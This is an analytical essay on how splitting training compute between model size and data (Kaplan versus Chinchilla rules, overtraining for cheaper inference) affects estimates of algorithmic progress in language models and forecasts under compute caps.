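Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, which process each token with only some of their parameters. Training compute depends on these active parameters. DeepSeek-V2 has 236 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active. Epoch AI's figure of 10²⁴ FLOP for its training implies about 7.9 trillion tokens, or roughly 380 per active parameter and 34 per parameter overall. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in 2025 with 288 billion active parameters out of nearly 2 trillion. Epoch AI's preliminary estimate of 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, made while Meta was still training the model, implies 30 trillion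 tokens, or about 105 per active parameter and 15 overall.

Whether such models count as overtrained therefore depends on whether one counts all their parameters or only the active ones. The Chinchilla loss function cannot be used to settle this because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to dense models, which have no inactive parameters. Inactive parameters improve predictions while adding little compute.

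### Overtraining to make use cheaper

Overtraining means training a model on more tokens than the compute-optimal number. It makes sense for a developer who expects many users, because keeping the model small saves compute on every request. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 44% of its compute for running finished models (inference). A rule that minimises only training compute does not account for inference compute.

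Sardana and colleagues put the two costs together. They fix the loss a model must reach and minimise

6ND + 2N × D_inf

where D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process over its lifetime in use. Without inference, the best split makes αA/N^α equal to βB/D^β. With inference in the sum, the condition becomes

αA/N^α = (1 + D_inf/3D) × βB/D^β

If the model processes three times as many tokens in use as in training, the bracket equals 2. The developer should then shrink the model until a 1% change in its size affects the loss twice as much as a 1% change in training data. If D_inf is small compared with D, the bracket is close to 1 and the Chinchilla rule still applies. Sardana and colleagues solve for N and D numerically because the equations have no closed-form solution.

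In their examples, the best model size and amount of training data depend on how much the model will be used. If a model must match the quality of a Chinchilla-optimal 7-billion-parameter model and process 100 billion tokens in use, the best choice is only slightly different, with 6 billion parameters and 1.18 times the training data. If it must match a 30-billion-parameter model and process 10 trillion tokens, the best choice is 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the data. Training then takes 29% more compute, but each token in use takes 55% less, so total compute falls by 28%.

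Llama 3 8B is a more extreme case. According to the refitted constants, a model with 34 billion parameters and about 640 billion training tokens would have reached the same loss with 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute instead of 7.2 × 10²³. But it would need over four times as much compute per token to run. The smaller model's savings in use exceed its extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens, which is three years at 10 billion tokens a day. That volume seems easy to reach for an open model that thousands of organisations run at once.

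All this assumes that more text keeps helping a small model. The Chinchilla experiments mostly stayed below 100 tokens per parameter, and some researchers had suggested that a model below a critical size could never match a Chinchilla-optimal one. To test the assumption, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The smallest model's loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the larger models' losses were still falling at up to 1,000. Average scores on a broad set of tasks also kept improving. Between 20 and 500 tokens per parameter, added compute reduced the loss at nearly the same rate at every ratio.

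They also found that the usual formula, when fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, overestimated how much additional tokens help at extremely high ratios. The 5.5× for Llama 3 8B is therefore probably too low.

Their own constants would be a poor replacement at the frontier. The fit to all their runs gives α = 0.18 and β = 0.24, which imply an optimum of about 0.7 tokens per parameter at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Yet the same runs showed that training below 20 tokens per parameter is less efficient. Constants fitted to models of up to 6 billion parameters can describe small overtrained models tolerably and still be useless for dividing a frontier budget between parameters and tokens.

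Running costs also depend on a model's architecture, not just its size. In *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025) found that models of the same size can differ in response time by up to 3.5×, depending on their architecture. They extended the Chinchilla formula to choose the architecture together with N and D. A developer can therefore recover some speed without shrinking the model.

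### Several attempts at each answer

Inference costs have grown since Sardana and colleagues wrote, because developers now let models work longer on each problem. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) treats this as a reason to move the split between model size and training data away from the training-only optimum. Roberts and colleagues measured the effect in one case, where a model makes several independent attempts at a problem and succeeds if any is correct. With the same inference compute, a model half the size can make twice as many attempts.

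They used 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters, most of them from the experiments by Porian and colleagues, and trained 21 heavily overtrained ones themselves. At their highest training budget, 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, they compared the best overtrained model with the best Chinchilla-optimal one on eight kinds of task, giving both the same inference compute. The overtrained model won every time. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the overtrained model had 37 million parameters and solved 49.9% with 27 attempts, while the Chinchilla-optimal model had 455 million and solved 27.3% with two. C = 6ND implies that the overtrained model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter.

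The overtrained models kept their lead after further training on three of the tasks, although the optimal amount of overtraining fell somewhat. Roberts and colleagues link that drop to earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune, a drawback that a FLOP calculation doesn't include.

How far this carries over to large models is uncertain. Several of the scores were close to zero, such as 0.14% against 0.07% on a set of easy science questions. Roberts and colleagues extended their fits to 10²⁵ FLOP, about 390,000 times their largest training budget. Counting a problem as solved when any attempt succeeds makes sense only if something can pick out the correct attempt, as tests can for code. For an essay or advice, 27 attempts by a weak model may be worth little.

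Reinforcement learning should also favor smaller models. The model has to generate many attempts during that stage, at 2N operations per token, so a smaller model uses less compute. If reinforcement learning took roughly a third of Grok 4's compute, xAI had a reason to keep the model small even apart from the compute needed to serve users.

### Limits on data

The scarcity of text has the opposite effect. For a budget of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the compute-optimal amount of training data is 36 trillion tokens under the refitted constants, more than twice what Meta used for Llama 3, and 122 trillion under the published ones. Overtraining at 100 tokens per parameter would take 91 trillion tokens on the same budget, which is also well above the refitted estimate.

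Suppose a developer has only 15 trillion tokens and doesn't want to repeat any. Using the whole compute budget requires a model with 5.6 trillion parameters, or 2.7 tokens per parameter. Under the refitted constants, this wastes compute by a factor of only 1.3, because the model is 2.4 times the optimal size. Under the published constants, the factor would be 3.4. A shortage of text can make a low ratio the best available choice, and an outsider who saw only the ratio might wrongly conclude that the developer was still following the Kaplan rule.

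Developers could instead repeat text. The Chinchilla formula counts repeated tokens in D as if they were new, but a model learns less from a passage the second time. Sardana and colleagues assume plenty of data in their own analysis, but cite work by Muennighoff and colleagues that adapts the formula to repeated tokens. Gundlach and colleagues raise the concern that ever larger datasets may also force developers to accept lower-quality text. In that case the last trillion tokens would improve the model less than the formula predicts, and the best model would be somewhat larger and trained on less text than the constants imply.

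### How much gain is left

The gain is worth very little for the largest dense models with known sizes. A perfect split between parameters and tokens would have saved Meta 7% of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia 2% for Nemotron-4, and both savings are smaller than the error in the formula. According to the refitted constants, any ratio between about 4 and 62 tokens per parameter at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs less than 20% more compute than the best ratio.

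Developers of overtrained models could still save training compute, but they gave up that saving on purpose. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, training on 100 tokens per parameter would take 1.35 times the minimum training compute, 200 would take 1.75 times, and 400 about 2.4 times. GPT-3's ratio of 1.7 tokens per parameter would take 1.5 times the minimum, so training on more than roughly 140 tokens per parameter takes more compute than keeping to GPT-3's ratio.

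By the formula, Llama 3 70B used 1.7× the training compute that an optimal split between parameters and data would have needed, and GPT-3 used 1.6×. Judged by training compute alone, Meta divided its budget no better than OpenAI had four years earlier. But Llama 3 70B was cheap enough for many people to run, while GPT-3 was expensive both to train and to use. Most of what developers gained from abandoning the old ratios seems to have gone into cheaper inference, which a compute-equivalent gain defined on training compute doesn't measure.

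Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation for the models trained with the most compute. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, but Epoch AI worked from a parameter count and a dataset size for only seven of them, none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For others, it estimated compute from hardware, cost or benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested the benchmark method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

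Better estimates of total compute would not help much, since C fixes only the product of N and D. Grok 4 could have used 20 tokens per parameter or 200 with the same 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Benchmark-based estimates also infer compute from performance, so a model that performed poorly because of a bad split would be listed with less compute than it used, hiding the waste.

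## Whether including the gain inflates measured algorithmic progress

Measures of algorithmic progress that compare training runs by total compute include the gain from better allocation, but measures that treat parameters and tokens as separate inputs should exclude it, because the split is then an input rather than part of the method. Published estimates use both approaches, and Gundlach and colleagues list the gain as a separate factor.

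### The regression behind the 22,000× figure

The most widely used estimate comes from Ho and colleagues. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known size, training data and loss on one of three standard collections of text. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla loss function in which both penalties shrink over time:

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

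Y is the publication date, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates at which the parameter and data penalties fall for models with the same N and D. Dividing b by β gives the growth rate of "effective data", the number of tokens an older method would have needed for the same penalty. Dividing a by α gives the equivalent rate for parameters. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the sum of these two growth rates is the growth rate of effective compute.

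In Ho and colleagues' preferred version of their model, effective compute doubles every 6.1 months. The median across all the versions they tried is 7.5 months, and they summarise the result as the required compute halving about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. A doubling time of 7.5 months gives 14.4 doublings over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, or a 22,000× gain. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation. Their data contain no direct example of a gain of even 10,000×, and they warn that the figure doesn't account for how the value of an innovation changes with scale. They give the gain from better scaling laws as one example.

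Suppose a developer in 2022 had used GPT-3's compute and method and changed only the split between parameters and data. The new model would have a lower loss, but a formula with the right exponents would predict that loss from the new N and D, without attributing any of the improvement to the passage of time. The gain would count as a change in scaling and would not raise a or b.

However, the fitted exponents, 0.083 for parameters and 0.030 for tokens, are wrong. They imply that the best N grows as C^0.27 and the best D as C^0.73, which is the Kaplan rule with its two exponents swapped. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters and 4.7 times its tokens, so moving from Gopher to Chinchilla raises the size term by 12% and lowers the data term by 4.5%. The formula therefore predicts an improvement only if the data term is more than 2.7 times the size term. If it predicts too small an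 improvement, the rest of Chinchilla's actual improvement goes into the error or, because later models tend to have more tokens, partly into the yearly rates.

Ho and colleagues suggest that the exponents are odd because about 80% of the models with known compute lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, a range in which the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws are hard to tell apart. They also tried versions with exponents that change over time, citing the Kaplan and Chinchilla papers as one motive. Those versions do not settle the matter, because splitting the compute budget differently does not change α and β.

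So the regression excludes the gain in principle but may include some of it in practice, though the amount cannot be large. With the refitted constants, even the Kaplan rule as written wastes only a factor of 2.3 in compute at 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, and nine-tenths of the models with known compute used less than that. If the trend included the full 1.6× gain that Ho and colleagues estimate for PaLM's scale, removing it would lower measured progress from 22,000× to about 13,800× and lengthen the halving time from 7.5 to 7.9 months. Removing the preprint's 4× would lengthen it to 8.7 months. Both changes are small compared with the halving time's interval of 2 to 22 months.

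### Selection bias

The low exponent for tokens may be a more serious problem than the change of allocation rule. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the regression assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in a given year. But some have better methods than others, and laboratories choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. The fitted exponent therefore mixes the effect of more tokens with the effect of unobserved differences in the quality of methods.

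The bias can go either way. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the regression attributes part of their advantage to data, so β comes out too high and algorithmic progress too low. If better methods let a laboratory compete using less data, both errors reverse. Whitfill simulated both cases using the real publication dates and token counts from the study by Ho and colleagues, with true progress set at 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns that the size of the bias depends on how much hidden variation one assumes.

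To guess which case applies, Whitfill compares the regression's β, about 0.04 in the preprint, with the 0.37 from controlled experiments. He concludes, as a first pass, that the regression overstates the rate of progress in data efficiency (b/β) about ninefold.

This is a ninefold cut in the growth *rate*. If it applied to effective compute as a whole, the gain over nine years would fall from 22,000× to about 3×. That is less than Ho and colleagues' estimate for the transformer alone (9.6×), and less than the 7.9× that Gundlach and colleagues measured in small experiments for all the changes since the LSTM. Selection is therefore unlikely to account for the whole difference in β. Another possible cause is the lack of a floor E in the regression. A given proportional fall in reducible loss is a much smaller proportional fall in total loss, so leaving out the floor should lower the exponents.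 Ho and colleagues give this little weight because adding a floor hardly changed their exponents, but they also say that their data give a poor estimate of the floor.

Whitfill's criticism does show how much the measured rate of progress depends on one poorly estimated exponent. In the regression's main estimates, a is practically zero and b is 0.038, so almost all the measured progress comes from dividing b by that exponent, 0.030. An error of 0.01 in the exponent changes the rate by a quarter or more, while including the whole allocation gain changes it by about a twentieth.

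### Comparing compute at a fixed loss

The simplest way to measure progress is to choose a level of performance and see how much less compute later models need to reach it. This measure includes the allocation gain. If someone in 2022 had matched GPT-3's loss with the same architecture, optimiser and kind of text, but with the best split of compute between model size and training data, the comparison would show 1.6× progress in two years.

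Ho and colleagues used such comparisons to check the regression. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a large transformer from 2019, halved every 11.7 months, and the compute needed to match ALiBi, a later model, halved every 16.6 months. The preprint used a different set of targets and reported halving times of 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 5.9 for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher. Ho and colleagues do not rely on this method because the result depends on the target, and few later models both match the target and have known compute.

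In image recognition, measured progress also depends on the accuracy target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on a standard test halved every 7.7 months, compared with 5.4 months for 84% and 0.7 months for 88%. High targets are close to the limit of what older methods can reach, where those methods need enormous amounts of compute, so the shorter halving time doesn't mean that the field improved eleven times as fast at the harder task.

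The same difficulty affects newer work that uses a general capability score instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls and how fast capability rises at fixed compute. Both estimates have very wide ranges, and the estimate for capability runs from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year. Too few of the starting models differ enough in compute to show whether the gains depend on scale, so such data cannot separate an allocation gain that grows with scale from steady progress from new ideas.

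Overtraining further complicates fixed-loss comparisons. Llama 3 70B exceeded the minimum compute for its loss by slightly more than GPT-3 did, so the change in allocation slightly reduces the progress measured between those two models, even though Meta trained Llama 3 after the Chinchilla paper. A fixed-loss series from GPT-3 to Chinchilla would show the gain from better allocation, but one that continued to Llama 3 8B, which used 5.5 times the minimum compute, would show a large drop in efficiency. Such a series reflects how developers chose to split compute between model size and data, for whatever reason, rather than what they knew about the best split.

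### The sum that gives 3,360×

Gundlach and colleagues try to account for progress from its parts. For the typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they multiply three factors:

- 352× for replacing LSTMs with transformers that follow the Kaplan rule
- 3.7× for the move from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule
- 2.6× for innovations that they treat as equally valuable at every scale, such as mixtures of experts

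The product is about 3,360×. Because the factors multiply, it is natural to compare their logarithms. The transformer makes up 72% of the product's logarithm, the allocation rule 16%, and the remaining innovations 12%.

If the allocation gain were 1.6× instead of 3.7×, the total would seem to drop to about 1,450×, and allocation's share to 6 or 7%. Progress from 2012 to 2023 would then average 1.9× a year instead of 2.1×. In that case, overestimating the allocation gain would have more than doubled the total.

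But the total does not depend on the 3.7× at all. Gundlach and colleagues never trained a transformer by the Kaplan rule. They trained transformers and LSTMs with enough tokens for the best split, extended both trends to 2023 budgets, and then calculated how much worse the transformer would have done under the Kaplan rule. The 352× is what remains of the transformer's advantage after dividing by 3.7. Their printed fits confirm this. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a well-split transformer of the early design matches an LSTM with about 1,400 times as much compute, which is close to 352 × 3.7 given the rounding of the exponents. A smaller allocation gain therefore means a larger transformer gain:

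| Allocation gain | LSTM to Kaplan-rule transformer | Total | Allocation's share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7× (published constants) | 352× | 3,360× | 16% |
| 2.4× (refitted constants, same budget) | about 540× | 3,360× | 11% |
| 1.6× (NeurIPS estimate) | about 810× | 3,360× | 6% |

The comparison starts with an LSTM and ends with a transformer, and both split compute well between parameters and data, so the choice of allocation rule cancels out. Including the gain from the Chinchilla rule changes how one divides the credit but not the total. It would inflate the total only if someone multiplied the transformer's roughly 1,300× by 3.7 again.

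The choice between 1.6× and 3.7× is minor compared with the other sources of uncertainty in the total. The trends are extrapolated over many orders of magnitude of compute from models with at most 29 million parameters. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they kept the coefficient fixed instead, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×.

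### Growth without a new idea

Including the gain does the most damage when someone keeps an old reference method and watches the multiplier rise over time. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1× a year. Against the written Kaplan rule, the gain at the start of a year and the gain after 4.1 times more compute are:

| Budget at the start (FLOP) | Published constants | Rise in a year | Refitted constants | Rise in a year |
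|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 7.3× to 12× | 1.7× | 3.9× to 5.9× | 1.5× |
| 10²⁴ | 18× to 32× | 1.8× | 7.8× to 12× | 1.6× |
| 10²⁵ | 46× to 87× | 1.9× | 17× to 28× | 1.7× |

With the published constants, the yearly rise approaches 2.05× at very large budgets. All of it comes from one discovery in 2022 and a growing budget. Someone who measured every new model against the Kaplan rule would report 50 to 90% progress a year even if researchers had found nothing since. For comparison, halving the required compute every 8 months amounts to 2.8× a year.

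The gain does not always rise with compute, because it depends on the reference. Under the refitted constants, it falls slightly as compute grows when compared with a developer who keeps GPT-3's ratio of tokens to parameters, and it is 1 at every budget when compared with the Chinchilla rule.

Gundlach and colleagues give a parallel case that does not involve allocation. They consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of this series relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year, because the advantage of transformers over LSTMs increases with scale. Its efficiency relative to ordinary dense transformers is always 2×, so it grows 0% a year. Progress measured against a fixed reference can therefore be rapid for as long as compute grows, without any improvement over the models one already has.

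The 0% is assumed rather than measured, because Gundlach and colleagues took a constant 2× advantage for mixtures of experts from the literature. Tillman disputes it in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Tillman cites one paper that puts the advantage at 7× for 10²² FLOP and another that puts it at 20× for 10²⁰ FLOP. The two estimates differ widely, but in both papers the advantage grows with compute. If the papers are right, the series improves against dense transformers too, though again without a new idea. The logical point about references still holds, but the example supports it less clearly than it seems to.

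Allocation is an unusually clear case because its gain is bounded. Each compute budget has an optimal split between parameters and data, and a developer who has reached it can gain nothing more by changing the split, even if the multiplier over the Kaplan rule keeps rising. With architectures, a growing advantage over LSTMs could be a sign of further gains, since a better architecture may exist that nobody has thought of.

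### The gain in months

Epoch AI, in its summary of the study by Ho and colleagues, equates the introduction of the Chinchilla scaling laws with 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress. The preprint by Ho and colleagues gives the gain as 2× to 4× for the large models of the time. At one halving every 8 months, a factor of 2 takes 8 months and a factor of 4 takes 16:

months = 8 × log₂(gain)

The NeurIPS estimate of 1.25× to 1.6× turns the same calculation into about 3 to 5 months. Since the revision came from Ho and colleagues themselves, the older range is out of date. It also matters which rate one divides by. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction implies a doubling about every 11 months:

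| Gain | Months at an 8-month halving time | Months at 2.1× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25× | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 1.6× | 5.4 | 7.6 |
| 2.4× | 10 | 14 |
| 3.7× | 15 | 21 |
| 4× | 16 | 22 |

Taken literally, the 73× gain over the implausible 112-trillion-parameter Kaplan model would equal more than four years of progress.

Subtracting the 3 to 5 months from the historical record would also be a mistake. If the regression mostly excludes the gain, as its form suggests, those months add to the 8-month trend and are not part of it. Ho and colleagues calculate the transformer's share by dividing the logarithm of 9.6 by the logarithm of the total, which gives 23%, or nearly two years. The same division gives 5% for a 1.6× allocation gain, but that would be the gain's share only if the total included all of it.

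### The case for counting it

The argument for treating the change of rule as algorithmic progress has three premises:

1. Algorithmic progress is any change in method that reduces the compute needed for a given loss.
2. The move to the Chinchilla rule reduced that compute.
3. The move was a change in method, because it came from research into how to train models and not from a larger budget.

Premise 1 is a definition, which Gundlach and colleagues adopt explicitly. A narrower definition that covers only new architectures and optimisers would exclude the shift to Chinchilla scaling, but it would also have to exclude learning-rate schedules and warmup length, since a developer changes those by changing a few numbers. Few people who measure algorithmic progress would want to exclude them.

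The second premise is true when the comparison is with GPT-3 and PaLM, where the saving is about 1.6× to 1.7×. That is modest, but most of the separate changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved less than 1.5×, including widely adopted ones. It would be hard to defend a list of algorithmic improvements that included a better activation function but left out the Chinchilla rule. The premise is weaker for later, overtrained models, whose developers gave up the saving on purpose. These developers still benefit from knowing the loss function, because they can use it to calculate how much training compute a smaller model will need.

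The third premise seems sound, although one can object that the better split was available all along. The same is true of most innovations in training, which need no new hardware or materials, only the knowledge that they work. The conclusion that the gain belongs in a historical account of what researchers learned therefore seems sound too.

### The case against

A gain should not be excluded from a measured rate of progress just because it happened once. One objection to including this gain is that people measure the rate in order to extend it, and a developer can correct the allocation only once. But the field also replaced LSTMs with transformers only once. A historical rate is an average over events of that kind, so excluding each one as unrepeatable would leave nothing to measure.

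A better version of the objection is that improving allocation further would save almost no more compute. The largest dense models with known sizes already split compute between model size and training data in a way that is close to optimal. No comparable limit is known for architectures or data quality. The gain can therefore be a legitimate part of past progress and still be a poor guide to future progress.

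Another objection is that the gain only reversed a mistake. The Kaplan rule was wrong mainly because of an uncounted layer and poor training of the smallest models. If the field lost efficiency when it adopted the rule and recovered it two years later, the net progress is zero. The sum by Gundlach and colleagues shows how the gain cancels in a comparison that starts before the mistake and ends after it. But the gain doesn't cancel if developers before 2020 split their budgets just as badly. They had no tested rule for large transformers, so the Kaplan rule may have improved on guesswork, and the correction may have been a second improvement. Supporting the objection would require an estimate of how well developers split their budgets before 2020, which none of these studies provides.

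The most important objection is that counting the gain credits algorithms with the effect of larger budgets. Against the Kaplan rule, the refitted constants give a gain of 3.9× at 10²³ FLOP and 17× at 10²⁵. Imagine a developer who goes from a Kaplan run at the smaller budget to a Chinchilla run at the larger one. Measured in well-split compute, the improvement is about 390×, and there are two ways to explain it:

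- If the developer changes the rule first, the rule contributes 3.9× and the larger budget 100×.
- If the budget grows first, under the Kaplan rule, it contributes only 23×, and the change of rule then contributes 17×.

Both accounts are correct, since part of the improvement requires the better rule and the larger budget together. Ho and colleagues face the same problem and use Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Averaging the logarithms here gives 8.2× for the rule and 48× for compute. This division is fair, but it is a convention and doesn't show what would have happened with less compute or without the discovery.

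The objection therefore holds against anyone who reports the full 17× as algorithmic progress and also counts the full 100× as growth in compute, because the product, 1,700×, is more than four times the real improvement. But it does not show that the gain should be left out. Someone who measures the saving at a stated budget, against what developers did at the time, counts about 1.6× once and attributes the rest of the improvement to compute.

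### What to extrapolate

For a forecaster who expects compute to keep growing, the easiest method is to extend past trends in performance. Those trends already combine larger budgets with the methods that benefit from them, so the forecaster need not separate compute from algorithms. If the forecaster does separate them, the algorithmic part must exclude the multiplier over the Kaplan rule. Combining its 1.7× a year with a trend of 2.8× would give 4.7× a year, but developers who already divide compute between parameters and data almost optimally would get none of the extra gain.

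The split matters a lot if compute stops growing, for instance because of a power shortage, a lack of money or an international limit on training runs. Forethought uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, which gave a gain of 21,400× from 2017 to 2025 along the historical path of compute. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain is only 155×, and the doubling time rises from about 7 months to about 13. Most of the 155× comes from the transformer, so progress after it would be slower still. The allocation gain contributes little to the lower figure, since the Kaplan rule wastes only about 7% of the compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

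The revised paper by Gundlach and colleagues has lower totals, so the exact doubling times may not hold, but the direction is the same. Some proposals to cap training runs assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year, which would soon make a cap useless. Tillman concludes that if much of that fall depended on growing budgets, a cap would hold for longer than its designers expect. By the same reasoning, it would be hard to keep developers from finding better methods while their budgets grow, because a method's advantage is easier to notice when it is large.

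*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the usual model of algorithmic progress with an extreme alternative. The usual model assumes that capability equals algorithmic quality times training compute, or A × T, and calculates A by dividing capability by compute. In the alternative, capability is min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms help only until A reaches T, and with fixed compute capability can never exceed T². Someone who applied the usual formula in that case would see steady algorithmic progress as long as compute grew, and would wrongly expect it to continue after compute stopped growing.

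They also give a reason not to infer too much from this. Developers may have found methods that favour large budgets *because* their budgets were growing. A developer who didn't expect more compute would have little reason to look for such methods and no way to test them, and would instead look for ways to make better use of small runs. If so, past progress at small scales understates what researchers could achieve if they concentrated on small runs. Tillman is similarly uncertain for a different reason, which is that future budget increases may make more or fewer methods worthwhile than past increases did.

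Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700× between 2019 and 2026, which supports the more optimistic view. That is about 2.5× a year at a modest, fixed target. The switch to transformers doesn't contribute to this reduction, because GPT-2 was already a transformer. Better allocation can explain little of it, because the gain from allocation is only about 1.25× at GPT-2's scale. This is a single target, and fixed-loss rates vary a good deal with the target, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress nearly stops when the target is fixed.

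The incentive argument does not apply to allocation itself. Researchers who put more effort into small runs might find a better optimiser or cleaner data, but the loss function fixes the best split for a given method, and knowing that split more precisely would save only a few per cent of compute. Forecasts of training efficiency for dense models should therefore assume almost no further gain from allocation and compare each new method with the best current practice at the same compute budget. If a new method changes the loss function, as mixtures of experts do, the best split changes too, and researchers have to find it again. The resulting saving is part of the new method's value, and it is larger the further the old split is from the new optimum.
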